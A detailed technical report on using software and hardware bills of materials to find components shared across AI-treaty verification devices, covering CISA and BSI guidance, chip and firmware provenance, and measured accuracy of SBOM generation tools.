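A cryptographic hash is a short value computed from a file's contents, and in practice two different files never produce the same one. If the executable library in both devices has the same hash, the devices contain the same code, even if the vendors give it different names. Different hashes don't prove that the source code differs, because compiling the same source for another processor, or with other options, produces a different file and so a different hash.

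Hashes of the source code avoid this problem. Many makers of embedded devices compile wolfSSL into their firmware, which leaves no separate library file to hash. For these products, wolfSSL's tool hashes each source file with OmniBOR, a scheme that identifies files by their contents, and combines the results into one value. An auditor can recompute this value from the public source code. Two vendors that compile the same files get the same value even if their processors differ, but leaving out a single file changes it. A treaty could also require the individual file hashes, which would reveal partial overlap.

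None of these methods reliably catches a few copied lines. Reichmann and colleagues cite an industry study of 211 million lines of code on GitHub, which found that 12.3% of lines in 2024 were copy-pasted. CISA allows authors to list borrowed code as a local version of the original project, but someone must first know where it came from.

### How deep the list must go

Where the 2021 minimum elements stopped at top-level dependencies, the 2026 text covers transitive ones too, but it adds: "There is no minimum depth."

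That sentence is better read to mean that no fixed number of levels is enough. The rest of the passage shows that CISA wants someone who learns of a new flaw to be able to conclude that a product is unaffected if its SBOM does not list the flawed component, and that conclusion is safe only if the list is complete. But a supplier that wants to stop early could still quote the sentence alone, because out of context it seems to let suppliers stop wherever they like.

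Requiring a fixed number of dependency levels would work badly for the tap and the sensor. The tap reaches the shared library in two steps, through the messaging package. The sensor reaches it in three, through the communications module and its firmware. A rule requiring two levels would put the library in the tap's SBOM but leave it out of the sensor's, and the dependency map would show no overlap.

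The EU's top-level rule would miss the library in both devices. Technical guideline TR-03183-2, from Germany's federal information-security office (BSI), requires SBOMs to trace each chain of dependencies through everything delivered with the product, as far as the first component outside the delivery. The library ships inside both devices, so both SBOMs should list it.

Depth also depends on what counts as a component, which official texts define differently. According to Reichmann and colleagues, BSI defines a component as a single executable file or an archive file. Read literally, this definition could leave out a library compiled into a larger firmware file. Reichmann and colleagues also find that the standard libraries bundled with a programming language count as components under Executive Order 14028 but not under the Cyber Resilience Act. They propose counting any externally sourced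 part that ships as executable code or runs with the product.

That definition fits verification devices well, except that it covers only "externally sourced" components. If the same company makes the tap and the sensor, its own code could be the shared component, and the definition would exclude it. CISA includes a producer's own components if they are identifiable as independent units, and a treaty should do the same.

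CISA also lets an SBOM link to separate SBOMs for its components, provided that the recipient can open all of them. The maker of the sensor's module could supply its own SBOM, and the sensor vendor could link to it instead of copying it. The treaty would need to give the inspecting party access to the module's SBOM too.

### Unknown and withheld

The 2021 text had one category for gaps, "known unknowns", which organisations found ambiguous. Under the 2026 text, authors who leave out required information should state whether they don't know it or are withholding it. They should also have a process for questions about redacted security information. CISA adds that an organisation may treat an SBOM as incomplete if the author withholds essential component data.

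If the sensor vendor doesn't know what is in the module's firmware, the inspecting party can ask the module's maker or analyse the firmware itself. If the vendor knows but won't tell, the obstacle is a trade secret or a government order, and the parties have to negotiate. They might agree to let a few inspectors see the entry under supervision.

The distinction also matters when the inspecting party reads the dependency map, because it cannot assume that two devices share no components if each one's bill of materials has a gap where the other's lists a cryptographic library. A treaty could require the parties to treat such a gap as a possible shared component until someone shows otherwise. This would also give vendors with nothing to hide a reason to fill the gaps.

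"Unknown" is the easier answer for a vendor under pressure to hide something, because it is hard to prove what the vendor knew. The annex could make that answer harder to give by requiring the vendor to state whom it asked, when, and what they replied.

SPDX 2 has a standard entry, `NOASSERTION`, which can mean that the author could not find out, did not try, or chose not to say. The AMD file uses it many times. CycloneDX lets an author mark a list of components as complete, incomplete or unknown, but these labels leave the reason for an omission unclear. The annex would therefore have to prescribe how to write "withheld" in each format.

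### Models and cryptography inside the device

The G7's supplementary elements for AI, from May 2026, matter only if a verification device contains a trained model. An analysis computer might use one to infer from power readings what kind of work the AI chips are doing. If the network-tap layer used a classifier adapted from the same published model, both could share a blind spot that no list of libraries would show. Zhang and colleagues record that CycloneDX has had fields for models and data since June 2023, and SPDX since version 3.0. *TAIBOM*, which promotes its own alternative, criticises both formats for lacking a cryptographic link between a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the data behind them. For a verification device, listing the original model, the training data and a hash of the weights would probably be enough.

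Cryptographic inventories are relevant to almost every verification device because the devices sign their logs. IBM proposed the first cryptographic bill of materials in December 2022, with fields for algorithms, key management and security protocols. Such an inventory can reveal overlap that an SBOM would miss. For example, two devices may use unrelated libraries but the same signature algorithm, so a mathematical break in that algorithm would defeat both. The CycloneDX project describes its standard as the only bill-of-materials standard with a cryptographic inventory, which is another reason to prefer it for these devices.

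### Fields for a treaty annex

The following list is an inference from commercial guidance and the wolfSSL records. For every component, the annex would have to make these entries mandatory:

- the original producer, with any distributor in a separate entry;
- the name, version, and any patches or build options that change the code;
- every purl and CPE name that applies;
- the hash of the executable file and its algorithm, plus hashes of the source files if the vendor compiled the component itself;
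- all dependency relationships, down to the last component that ships in the device, and the build tools;
- the generation context, which should be the build or a later stage for the exact version installed;
- "unknown" or "withheld" for each gap, with the reason;
- the algorithms and protocols of any cryptographic component, and the origin and hash of any trained model.

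## Recording chips, boards and firmware

Even an SBOM with all these fields would not list the microcontroller that the tap and sensor share, so the inspecting party also needs an HBOM. The main US guidance on writing one is CISA's *A Hardware Bill of Materials (HBOM) Framework for Supply Chain Risk Management* (2023). A working group of government agencies and technology companies wrote it so that buyers could ask every vendor for the same information in the same form.

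### Breaking a device into parents and children

The supplier starts by taking the product apart on paper. Anything that consists of smaller parts is a parent, and the parts are its children. Each parent gets its own HBOM, and part numbers link the HBOMs together. For the power sensor, the result might look like this:

```
HBOM 1: power sensor
    measuring board
    communications module
    case
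HBOM 2: measuring board
    current-sensing chip
    analogue-to-digital converter
HBOM 3: communications module
    microcontroller
    memory chip
    network chip
```

The shared microcontroller appears only in HBOM 3. If the sensor vendor buys the module ready-made and stops at HBOM 1, its list will be accurate but won't show the overlap. CISA warns that key information can stay hidden inside an assembly and advises buyers to check that the breakdown is detailed enough, but sets no minimum depth. A treaty could require a separate HBOM for every assembly that contains a chip.

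*Comparing Bills of Materials* (2024) illustrates the same problem with a Raspberry Pi, a small ready-made computer, mounted inside a consumer product. The product's HBOM could refer to the Raspberry Pi's own HBOM or copy its contents, and there is no accepted rule for choosing between them. CISA's method favours separate, linked HBOMs. As with linked SBOMs, the inspecting party would need access to all of them.

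### Filling in the seven categories

The supplier then uses up to 47 fields in seven categories to describe the product and its components. The table's last column is an inference about verification devices.

| Category | Typical fields | Use in finding shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| HBOM header | Author, dates, product number | Identifies the device |
| Finished product details | Product version | Shows which revision the HBOM describes |
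| Entity name | Suppliers and manufacturers | Reveals shared companies |
| Entity location | Headquarters, factories, test sites | Reveals shared factories and countries |
| Component part information | Part numbers, part type, description | Reveals shared parts |
| Component part details | Component version | Separates revisions of a chip or its firmware |
| Production details | Quantity, lead time, date code, chip technology | Date codes can reveal a shared batch |

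Chips need several entries because the company that sells a chip often doesn't make it. A foundry, which is a factory that makes chips for other companies, may produce the silicon, and a third firm may package and test it. CISA gives two fictional examples:

| Entry | Chip from a foundry | Chip from the supplier's own factory |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | ACMEcom | ACMEcom |
| Manufacturer | Semiconductor Foundry Ltd, Fab 10 | ACMEcom, Fab A |
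| Assembly and test | XYZ Inc. | XYZ Inc. |
| Manufacturing technology | 10 nm | 180 nm |

Suppose the tap contains the first chip and the sensor contains the second. The chips come from different factories and would have different part numbers, so a list of part numbers alone would not show that XYZ handles both. A saboteur at XYZ might be able to tamper with both chips, or pass chips that someone else had altered.

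Shared ownership could also go unnoticed if two testing firms in the same group have different names. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal to add companies' finances and organisational relationships to SBOMs and HBOMs, which might reveal such a link.

The supplier field is ambiguous. CISA defines it as the component's supplier if the buyer did not purchase the component directly from the original manufacturer, and its example is a fictional distributor, Component World. In the chip examples, though, the supplier is the chip company, ACMEcom. The 2026 guidance on SBOMs replaced "supplier name" with "producer" to remove a similar ambiguity. A treaty could remove the ambiguity for hardware with separate fields for the designer, the foundry, the testing firm and the seller.

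There is also a field for a component's hash, but a physical part has no file contents to hash. CISA's sample value looks like an assigned serial identifier. Comparing HBOMs therefore depends mostly on part numbers and company names, which suppliers often write differently.

### The "Clustering: Risks" use case

CISA's framework has eight use cases: three for compliance, two for security and three for availability. One of the availability cases, "Clustering: Risks", is to assess "commonalities/single-points-of-failure" and their probable effect on the supply chain. A buyer might use it to find out how many products would be delayed if one factory closed. The framework cites an earlier report on COVID-19, which concluded that customers needed to see where they relied on a single supplier or region.

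An inspecting party could run much the same search, grouping components by part number, manufacturer and factory to see which groups include components from more than one verification layer. But inspectors and commercial buyers would interpret the results differently. A buyer can reduce the risk of a shortage by holding spare stock from the same factory, but this wouldn't help an inspector if someone at that factory had sabotaged the stock. Commercial buyers may even want more sharing, since in the companion use case, "Clustering: Optimize", they look for commonalities to gain efficiency.

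"Clustering: Risks" calls for the header, entity names and locations, component part information and production details. In practice, these cover 43 of the 47 fields, leaving out the product's version and hash and each component's version and datasheet. Although version numbers matter little in a shortage, they are important in a search for shared flaws because a flaw may affect only one revision of a chip.

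The security use case for products and components includes these four fields but leaves out locations and date codes, so an inspecting party should ask for the fields of both use cases. Together the two cover all 47 fields, although the inspecting party could probably do without lead times and component sizes.

### Gaps in the framework

The framework is voluntary. Its working group said in 2023 that HBOMs needed wider industry discussion and proof-of-concept testing before suppliers and buyers could exchange them easily. An HBOM describes a product at the time of sale. CISA suggests a new one may be reasonable when the vendor changes the version, but sourcing can change without a new version number, so a treaty could require an HBOM for each production batch.

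Of the 47 fields, CISA found direct equivalents for only 10 in the SBOM format CycloneDX and 11 in SPDX, and none for the 15 fields that record locations. Its mapping also puts the component's manufacturer in the SBOM's supplier field and has no place for the component's supplier. A converter that followed this mapping for the foundry-made chip above would list the foundry as the supplier and omit ACMEcom.

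Newer formats have narrowed this gap. The hardware profile in SPDX 3.1 can describe hardware and software in one tree, and related profiles cover the supply chain and cryptography. SPDX uses "HBOM" for an inventory that also lists software libraries, while CISA's definition excludes SBOM information, so a treaty would have to define the term.

CISA leaves techniques for verifying an HBOM's origin and integrity to future work. It also leaves open what right customers have to receive an HBOM and which contract clauses they would need. A treaty could settle the two questions about access.

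Firmware doesn't fit neatly into either a software or a hardware bill of materials. CISA says its framework gives basic information about firmware, such as its provider, but doesn't examine where the firmware came from. However, the framework's field list has no separate entry for the provider and mentions firmware only in the version fields. A supplier could work around this by listing the firmware as a separate component of type "software". Otherwise, the sensor vendor might write "Firmware Version 13.3.3.2" beside the communications module without saying who wrote the firmware or what libraries it contains.

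### An HBOM requirement that regulators dropped

US regulators considered requiring HBOMs for connected vehicles. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a final rule, effective 17 March 2025, that prohibits transactions in certain vehicle communications hardware linked to foreign adversaries.

According to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns*, companies no longer have to submit an HBOM with their declarations of conformity. Instead, they must keep records showing that they examined their supply chains, and those records could include HBOMs. The rule therefore encourages companies to investigate their suppliers but may not produce inventories that anyone can compare.

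Commercial secrecy is likely to remain an obstacle. OODA Loop's *What Do You Know About HBOM?* (2025) summarises two talks by the security specialist Allan Friedman, who expects industry to resist HBOMs because companies treat their supplier relationships as a competitive advantage. He argues for HBOMs that can attest to risks without exposing trade secrets. That may be enough for a buyer who only wants to know whether a product contains a banned part, but an inspecting party needs more because it has to compare each supplier in one device with those in another.

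### Signed records for individual chips

Some chip makers now provide more detail than a part number. AMD's customers can scan a barcode or enter a serial number to get an HBOM for an individual chip, digitally signed by AMD. The record includes the production lot, the factory's location, the wafer (the silicon disc the chip was cut from) and the chip's position on it. AMD uses the draft SPDX 3.1 hardware profile and aligns its records with CISA's framework.

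With such records, an inspecting party could see whether the processors in two analysis computers came from the same batch. That would help if someone had tampered with a particular batch, but not if the processors had a design flaw, which could affect every chip of the same model.

The signature shows that AMD issued the record and that nobody altered it afterwards, but not that the record is true. AMD also provides the service that checks an HBOM against AMD's records. A party that suspects AMD of cooperating with the US government would gain little assurance from that check. The service covers AMD's own chips at first, so the rest of the circuit board needs other records.

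*Supply Chain Assurance Using TCG Technology* (Schiffman and Wiseman, 2024) describes an approach from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, in which each company in the supply chain signs its own HBOM record, so a false record would have a named signer. A root of trust, a component that the device's other security functions rely on, binds the records to the device. If the tap and the sensor used the same model of root of trust, that component would belong on the dependency map too.

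A NIST guide demonstrates a related method for laptops and servers. Vendors store information inside each device, and buyers use it to confirm that the internal components are genuine.

### Firmware inventories from the build and the finished image

Firmware developers can generate an SBOM when they build the firmware, as *Generate a wolfBoot SBOM for Make, CMake, IAR, and Zephyr* (Ishikiriyama, 2026) explains. wolfBoot is a bootloader, the program that starts a device and then launches the rest of its software. One version of wolfBoot can produce many different firmware images, depending on the processor and the signature algorithm. The SBOM tool therefore reads both the settings file and the compiler options from the actual build. An SBOM based on only one of these could describe a bootloader that was never built.

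wolfBoot includes part of the wolfSSL library, and its SBOM lists that library as a separate component. In almost every configuration it also records that the image contains only wolfSSL's cryptographic code and not its code for secure network connections. If the tap used wolfSSL for messaging and the sensor used wolfBoot, an inspecting party could see the overlap and roughly how far it extended.

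Such a comparison could miss shared components because of the tool's limits. The tool leaves out a chip vendor's software development kit if the kit is outside the wolfBoot source folder, and it doesn't list the compiler's runtime code. It also treats several related libraries, including wolfTPM and wolfHSM, as part of wolfBoot. If a tap used wolfTPM directly and a sensor contained it through wolfBoot, the comparison might therefore not show that they share it.

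wolfBoot's SBOM has one hash for the whole set of source files, and one of those files comes from the vendor's signing key. Two vendors with identical code but different keys would therefore get different hashes, which is another reason for a treaty to require individual file hashes.

An SBOM from the firmware company 3mdeb (2026) shows what an inspecting party might receive for an analysis computer. It covers the firmware of an ASRock server board with an AMD processor. Of its 86 entries, 83 name AMD as the supplier. The other three are the GCC compiler and two open-source firmware projects, coreboot and LinuxBoot.

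The list gives the versions of many separate pieces of AMD firmware, including the bootloader and operating system of the security processor inside the main chip. But it omits their hashes and the libraries AMD used to build them. AMD's "Trusted OS" could therefore contain the same cryptographic library as the tap, and the SBOM wouldn't show it.

The same file also lists identifiers for AMD's public keys. If two boards list the same key for checking firmware signatures, anyone who stole the matching private key could probably sign malicious firmware for both. A dependency map should therefore include signing keys as well as code. Vendors of proprietary firmware also offer inventories. For example, AMI generates SBOMs in SPDX and CycloneDX formats for its customers.

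### The digital substation as a worked example

*Substation Bill of Materials* (Yurrebaso, Ibañez and Longueira-Romero, 2025) presents a single inventory of an electrical substation's hardware and software, built in CycloneDX format. It offers a model for verification sites because a modern digital substation also contains networked devices from several vendors, and its operator needs to know which of them a flaw affects.

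In the substation inventory, the substation depends on its devices, and each device depends on its firmware. A separate list records the services that each device offers over the network. The researchers added a "substation" component type, which CycloneDX lacked. They designed the inventory so that software could generate it from the configuration file that the industry's communications standard already requires for each substation. An AI data centre would need an equivalent file listing every verification device.

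In a test on a laboratory substation, Dependency-Track, a free program for analysing bills of materials, read all of the inventory except the new component type, which it did not support, and drew the dependency graph. It also reported one flaw as two vulnerabilities, once for the firmware and once for the device that ran it. Counted this way, a flaw in firmware that two devices shared could produce four alerts on a treaty's dependency map. The inspecting party should group alerts by cause, because the number of devices that one flaw affects matters more than the number of alerts.

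The test also showed that such an inventory can easily have gaps. The hardware version was "unknown" for one of the two sample devices and what looks like a product name for the other. Firewalls and control computers were not in the configuration file, so someone would have to add them by hand. The inventory listed each device's firmware, but not the libraries inside it or the device's chips. Treaty parties could keep the same structure and link each device to an HBOM and each firmware entry to its own SBOM.

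### No measurements of completeness

Yurrebaso and colleagues tested whether the format worked but did not test whether the inventory was complete. As of December 2026, no one appears to have published measurements of how complete HBOMs are. Zhang and colleagues searched four research databases for work on five kinds of bill of materials, including HBOMs, but all the data-quality studies they report cover software.

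There is therefore no published figure for an HBOM's recall, the share of a device's real components that it lists. Treaty parties could measure recall by dismantling a few devices and comparing the parts with the vendors' lists. Until someone does this, two HBOMs with no parts in common are only weak evidence that the devices are independent.

### Below the part number

Even a complete HBOM would miss some shared components, because two chips with different part numbers, suppliers and foundries can contain the same circuit. *Left of Fab* (2024) compares licensed circuit designs to software libraries, because chip designers reuse ready-made blocks for processors, memory, communications and sensors. It names untraceable changes to these blocks as a security concern.

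The random-number flaw in the earlier example could arise if the tap and the sensor used microcontrollers from rival companies that had both licensed the same faulty random-number generator. Both devices might then produce weak keys, even though their HBOMs would show no overlap.

One package can also hold several chiplets, small pieces of silicon that may come from different factories. *Reward-based Blockchain Infrastructure for 3D IC Supply Chain Provenance* (2024) warns that an attacker could place a malicious chiplet inside the package, although the attacks reported so far were on older kinds of hardware. An HBOM that lists one manufacturer for the whole package could hide a chiplet that two products share.

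Chip designers also use design software to turn a circuit description into a physical layout, and foundries use patterned plates called masks to print that layout onto silicon. An error in the software could affect chips from several companies, and someone with access to the masks could alter every chip printed from them. CISA's framework has no fields for licensed designs, design software or masks. AMD's provenance records run from "design hand-off to finished silicon", so they start after the designers have chosen their licensed blocks and software.

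Some code is built into the chip. AMD's *PSP FW Delivery Release Note* describes two stages of the security processor's bootloader as "off-chip", which implies that earlier code is fixed inside the chip. An SBOM made from the board's firmware, like the one from 3mdeb, would not list that code. A flaw in it can be especially serious because an ordinary firmware update usually cannot replace the code.

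A treaty could extend CISA's method to these hidden parts. The framework already allows an HBOM to describe a single chip, so a treaty HBOM could list the chip as the parent and its chiplets, licensed blocks and built-in code as children. Chip makers would probably object to naming their licensors. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan largely avoid that problem, because anyone can read the design.

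An open design doesn't prove what is in the delivered chip. Bunnie Studios' *Supply Chain Security Talk* argues that openness does little by itself to secure a supply chain, because someone can change the product between the check and its use. The inspecting party would still have to physically examine sample chips. It could limit both the extra disclosure and the examination to chips that generate keys or sign logs.

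## Producing the software inventory and measuring what it misses

Researchers have tested SBOM tools on thousands of programs and found that the same tool can list every dependency in one project and none in another. The result usually depends on the project's records, because most tools read little besides the dependency lists that other software has generated. Much of the code in verification devices will probably be written in C, and C projects often lack these lists.

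### Source files, the build and the finished binary

A tool can generate an SBOM from a program's source files, during the build that turns them into executable code, or from the finished binary that goes into the device.

| Point | What the tool examines | What it can miss | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source files | Code and the developers' lists of required libraries | Libraries that enter during the build; exact versions, if nobody fixed them | Anyone with the source code |
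| Build | The files and settings that the build system uses | The contents of ready-made binaries; anything added later | Usually only the producer |
| Finished binary | The executable, firmware image or installed system | Libraries merged into a larger file | Anyone with a copy of the software |

Most SBOM tools work from source files. *A Landscape Study of Open Source and Proprietary Tools* counted 38 that did so in 2024, compared with nine that analysed finished software and five that ran during the build. Thirty-three of the 38 read manifests, the files in which developers list the libraries a program needs. Many tools copied the manifest without checking whether the program used those libraries, so an SBOM can list components the software doesn't contain, as well as omit some that it does.

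A lockfile is a better record than a manifest. The package manager, a program that downloads libraries for developers, writes the lockfile after working out exactly which versions to install. The tap's manifest might specify "secure messaging, version 2 or later", while its lockfile would list the exact version and the cryptographic library that the messaging library depends on.

Some tools run the package manager or execute the project's code. Reichmann and colleagues note that this can improve accuracy but creates a security risk, because SBOM tools often run on important servers. An inspecting party that regenerates a vendor's SBOM this way should use an isolated computer.

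### Libraries that leave no record

Developers can add a library without using a package manager. The tap's developers, for example, might copy the cryptographic library's source files into their own project. *Towards Understanding Third-party Library Dependency in C/C++ Ecosystem* (2022) explains that this kind of copying involves no management tool, so the library has no manifest entry. To find the library, a tool has to compare the project's code with a database of known libraries.

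Static linking hides a library in a different way, by merging it into the program's executable file during the build. A tool that examines the finished firmware may detect only one large program, but one that runs during the build could record the library before the merge.

Manual installation is more likely on the analysis computers. An engineer might download a program with a script or copy it from another machine. The operating system's package manager has no record of that program, so a tool that relies on the package manager will miss it.

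The sensor's communications module is harder still to inventory because it arrives with its firmware already built. Even a build-time tool at the sensor vendor would record that firmware as a single file from an outside supplier.

### The difference a lockfile makes

In *Mind the Gap*, Prado, Boinot and colleagues (2026) compared three widely used tools, Syft, Trivy and cdxgen, on 2,050 JavaScript and 1,276 Rust projects from GitHub. They generated a fresh lockfile for each project and used it as the ground truth, so the percentages below are recall against that lockfile.

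| Tool | JavaScript with lockfile | Rust with lockfile | JavaScript without | Rust without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cdxgen | 98.72% | 99.34% | Nearly complete if the project installs | 3.2% |
| Syft | 43.78% | 100% | Empty | Empty |
| Trivy | 32.71% | 83.85% | Empty | Empty |

Syft and Trivy scored badly on JavaScript mainly because they leave out development dependencies, the packages developers use for building and testing. In one project, Syft listed all 2,249 packages the product needs to run and none of the 4,930 development packages. Leaving these out would be reasonable if done consistently, but Syft listed both kinds in projects that used two other package managers. So two vendors using different package managers could run the same version of Syft and deliver inventories with different scopes. If the treaty requires build tools on the list, the parties should check that the chosen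 SBOM tool includes them.

The empty results are more worrying, because Syft and Trivy gave no error or warning when they produced an SBOM with no components for code without a lockfile. Prado and colleagues point out that missing lockfiles are common, since library developers often leave them out of their published code. Reichmann and colleagues found that another tool, ORT, stops with an error by default when expected files are missing. That is safer for a treaty, because a vendor can't mistake a failed scan for a finished inventory. The inspecting party could also ask for the lockfiles along with the SBOM.

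Smaller omissions are harder to notice. The tested version of cdxgen skipped any lockfile in a folder named "examples", which accounts for some of its missing packages.

cdxgen does try to find copied libraries by looking for names and version numbers in file names. It gives such entries a confidence score of 0.25, compared with 1.0 for an entry from a lockfile, and some are nonsense, such as a component called "for" with the version "license". A copied C library would escape this check unless its file names happened to include a version number.

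These conditions were favourable because every project had at least 1,000 stars on GitHub and the researchers dropped any they could not install. The figures show what the tools can do when good records exist.

### Six tools and 3,287 projects

Earlier researchers had no such answer key. In a 2024 differential analysis, Yu and colleagues ran four tools on 7,876 GitHub projects and compared the results, which showed where the tools disagreed but not which was right.

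For *SBOM Generation Tools in the Python Ecosystem*, Cofano, Benedetti and Dell'Amico (2024) wrote 12 small Python projects with the same dependencies but different project-management tools, so they knew what each SBOM should contain. Syft and Trivy omitted every dependency that had no version number. When a project allowed a range of versions, Syft sometimes recorded a specific version anyway, such as 1.1.0 for "1.1.*" (any release in the 1.1 series). The paper cites Yu's finding that only about 46% of dependencies in one common type of Python manifest had an exact version, so the tools would often encounter dependencies without one. For an inspecting party, an invented version could be worse than a blank, because it might suggest that two devices contain different releases when they contain the same one.

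Wang and colleagues did the broadest of these tests. They ran six tools (Syft, cdxgen, ORT, ScanCode, GitHub's gh-sbom and Microsoft's sbom-tool) on 1,030 C and C++ projects, 1,098 Java projects and 1,159 Python projects. They did this with the versions available in October 2024 and again a year later, producing 55,444 SBOMs in all.

To measure agreement, they divided the number of packages that two tools both listed by the length of the longer list. If one tool lists 100 packages, another lists 40, and ten match, the agreement is 10%. The averages across pairs of tools were about that low:

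| Language | Agreement between tools, 2024 | Agreement between tools, 2025 | Agreement between a tool's 2024 and 2025 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and C++ | 7.84% | 6.77% | 51.62% |
| Java | 12.77% | 8.70% | 52.61% |
| Python | 10.09% | 8.42% | 46.96% |

A tool that includes transitive dependencies will disagree with one that doesn't, even if both are correct by their own rules, so low agreement does not mean that 90% of the entries are wrong. The last column matters for comparing devices because if the tap vendor generated its SBOM in 2024 and the sensor vendor used the same tool in 2025, differences between the files could come from an update to the tool. The treaty should specify the tool and its version, and require new SBOMs for every device when either changes.

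Even hashes were sometimes inconsistent. Two tools gave different SHA-1 hashes for what appeared to be the same file in the same project. Wang and colleagues blame inconsistent file naming and a lack of instructions for reproducing the hashes. A treaty that relies on hashes would need to specify exactly which bytes to hash.

To measure accuracy, the researchers checked 100 of the Python projects by hand and identified 660 packages. They could then calculate precision (the share of listed components that are actually present) and recall (the share of components present that are listed).

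| Tool | Projects with a usable SBOM | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gh-sbom | 36 | 73.84% | 58.50% |
| cdxgen | 98 | 29.78% | 42.96% |
| sbom-tool | 100 | 14.50% | 24.38% |
| ORT | 84 | 12.01% | 16.90% |
| Syft | 100 | 17.69% | 12.39% |
| ScanCode | 100 | No matches | No matches |

gh-sbom looks best partly because it produced results for only 36 projects. It depends on a GitHub feature that the owners of many projects had switched off. The precision figures may be too harsh, since some of the extra packages could be real transitive dependencies missing from the answer key. The low recall is harder to excuse because the answer key contained dependencies that were fairly easy to find.

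No tool got more than 20% of suppliers or licences right. Some information was missing because the project's own files didn't include it. They gave no explicit version for 74.4% of the 660 packages, so a tool could determine those versions only by installing the software or guessing.

Syft found 12% of the packages in these Python projects and 100% in the Rust projects that Prado and colleagues tested. Differences in method explain some of this gap, but whether the projects had complete lockfiles probably explains much more.

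### Files that package records do not explain

*Software Dark Matter* (Reddypalle, Roellke and Torres-Arias, 2026) examined the files in finished software to find how many of them were accounted for by package records. Its main sample was container images, which bundle a program with the files it needs to run. An analysis computer could well receive its software in this form.

One study examined the Debian- and Ubuntu-based images among the 5,000 most downloaded on Docker Hub, which made up about half of the 5,000. Package records left an average of 30% of an image's files unexplained, with a median of 21%. The unexplained share was below 5% in about 22% of images, but no image was fully explained. These figures exclude each image's first layer, which often comes from another supplier.

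Many of these files are settings or scripts rather than libraries, so the 30% doesn't mean that an SBOM would miss 30% of components. When the researchers kept only files that the running program could reach or that looked sensitive, about 1% of all files remained.

Some of the remaining files were dangerous. An image for Jenkins, a system for building software, contained private keys for secure remote login. The keys were created once, when the image was built, so every computer started from that image shared them. An attacker who downloaded the image could impersonate any of those computers. The Jenkins team fixed the flaws, which were scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. Two verification devices started from such an image would also share a key, and the key would not appear in a list of their libraries.

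Reddypalle and colleagues also cite a study of manual installation by Kawaguchi and colleagues, which covered more than 3,500 Docker Hub images. In 51% of the images, someone had installed at least one package by hand. Prominent SBOM tools missed between 30% and 70% of these installations, and 22.7% of the packages that ran went unidentified. These figures are closer to a direct measure of missing components than the count of unexplained files is.

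In Java, the problem was concentrated in a small group of packages. The researchers found nothing unexplained in the 1,000 most popular packages on Maven Central, the main Java library site. They then selected 4,889 packages whose names suggested they contained copies of other libraries. These had about 12 dependencies on average, of which nearly six were hidden. Popular, well-run projects may therefore give a misleading picture of specialised ones.

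An SBOM can also list a component but give the wrong version. Among the Jenkins plugins, 57 shipped with a different version of a library than their records listed. An inventory made from those records could list a safe version when the plugin contained a vulnerable one.

Another test covered production computers at a software company with about 9,000 engineers and a central system for managing SBOMs. Even there, automatic configuration tools had fetched programs from outside the package manager, in some cases from websites that no longer existed. Routine maintenance could change an analysis computer in a data centre in the same way. The inspecting party should ask for a new SBOM after any change to the installed software, even if the vendor has not issued a new release.

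### What carries over to C code and firmware

None of these researchers measured SBOMs for embedded firmware, which is what taps and sensors will mostly run. The closest evidence is a 2024 test by Halbritter and Merli on web applications and system-level software. According to *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, no tool in that test produced complete and accurate SBOMs across the projects. But the test used only four projects, so it gives little indication of how often tools fail.

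Tools often disagree about what C and C++ software contains, but their accuracy has not been measured as it has for Python. Wang and colleagues found that tools agreed least on these languages in both years, which they attribute to weaker support from package managers. Their hand-checked answer key covered only Python. *Towards Understanding Third-party Library Dependency in C/C++ Ecosystem* shows why making one for C would be difficult. The researchers' scanner had to read the files of 21 package-management tools and also search for copied code.

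The percentages from JavaScript, Rust and Python should not be applied to a sensor's firmware. The dependence on package records still applies, and probably makes results worse for C, which has fewer records to read. The Python and container results are more relevant to analysis computers, which may well run Linux with some Python software.

Developers can also write firmware in Rust, and both Syft and cdxgen produced nearly complete lists for Rust projects with a lockfile. Designers of new verification devices could count this as a reason to choose a language with good package records.

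The treaty parties could also make the missing measurement themselves. They could write a small firmware program with known libraries, one installed through a package manager, one copied into the source, one statically linked and one inside a ready-made binary, following the approach of Cofano and colleagues. Running the candidate tools on this program would show which libraries each tool misses before any vendor has to use it.

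### Is SBOM data reliable now?

In its 2026 minimum elements, CISA says SBOM tools have advanced "far beyond the capability and functionality of tools available in 2021" and concludes that buyers can demand more information than before.

That could be true of the tools' capabilities even if many of the SBOMs they produce are still poor. The tests by Prado and colleagues, published two months later, support both points. For JavaScript, cdxgen filled in hashes for 98.2% of components and recorded the generation context, two fields that are new in the 2026 document. Syft and Trivy filled in neither, so a vendor that used either tool's output unchanged would not meet the new baseline.

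The one-year follow-up by Wang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with CISA's optimism. It found that agreement between SBOMs did not improve between October 2024 and October 2025, as one would expect if better tools were making them reliable.

In CISA's favour, most of these tests resemble what an outsider can do with public source code. A vendor knows its own product, can generate the SBOM during the build, and can correct the result by hand. The tests don't show how accurate a careful vendor's SBOM would be, but they do show that an inspecting party can't assume an SBOM is accurate just because it came from a well-known tool or passed a format check. All six tools that Wang and colleagues tested, including the one that found none of the 660 packages, filled in every field that the SBOM formats themselves require.

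Unreliable tools also make it harder to hold anyone responsible for a gap in the inventory. Reddypalle and colleagues observe that without an agreed standard of accuracy, producers can plausibly blame a missing component on the software that generated the list. A vendor under pressure from a host government could give the same excuse. Testing the tool in advance would weaken that excuse, because both sides would know what the tool can find.

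Using more than one tool may also help. Reddypalle and colleagues cite an experiment in which nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies in the same application. The researchers who ran it advised against relying on a single scanner.

### Generating the SBOM during the build

One response to these results is to have the build system produce the inventory instead of reconstructing it afterwards. In OpenSSF's podcast episode *Accurate Swift SBOMs* (2026), Apple engineers Ev Cheng and Sam Khouri argue that tools that scan manifests report too many or too few dependencies. The build system has more information because it decides what goes into the finished program.

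The programming language Swift is adopting this approach. A proposal to add SBOM generation to its package manager passed review in February 2026 (Franz (2026), in *[Accepted] SE-0509*). *[Pitch] Software Bill of Materials (SBOM) Generation for Swift Package Manager* describes how the original version would work, but the accepted version may differ in detail.

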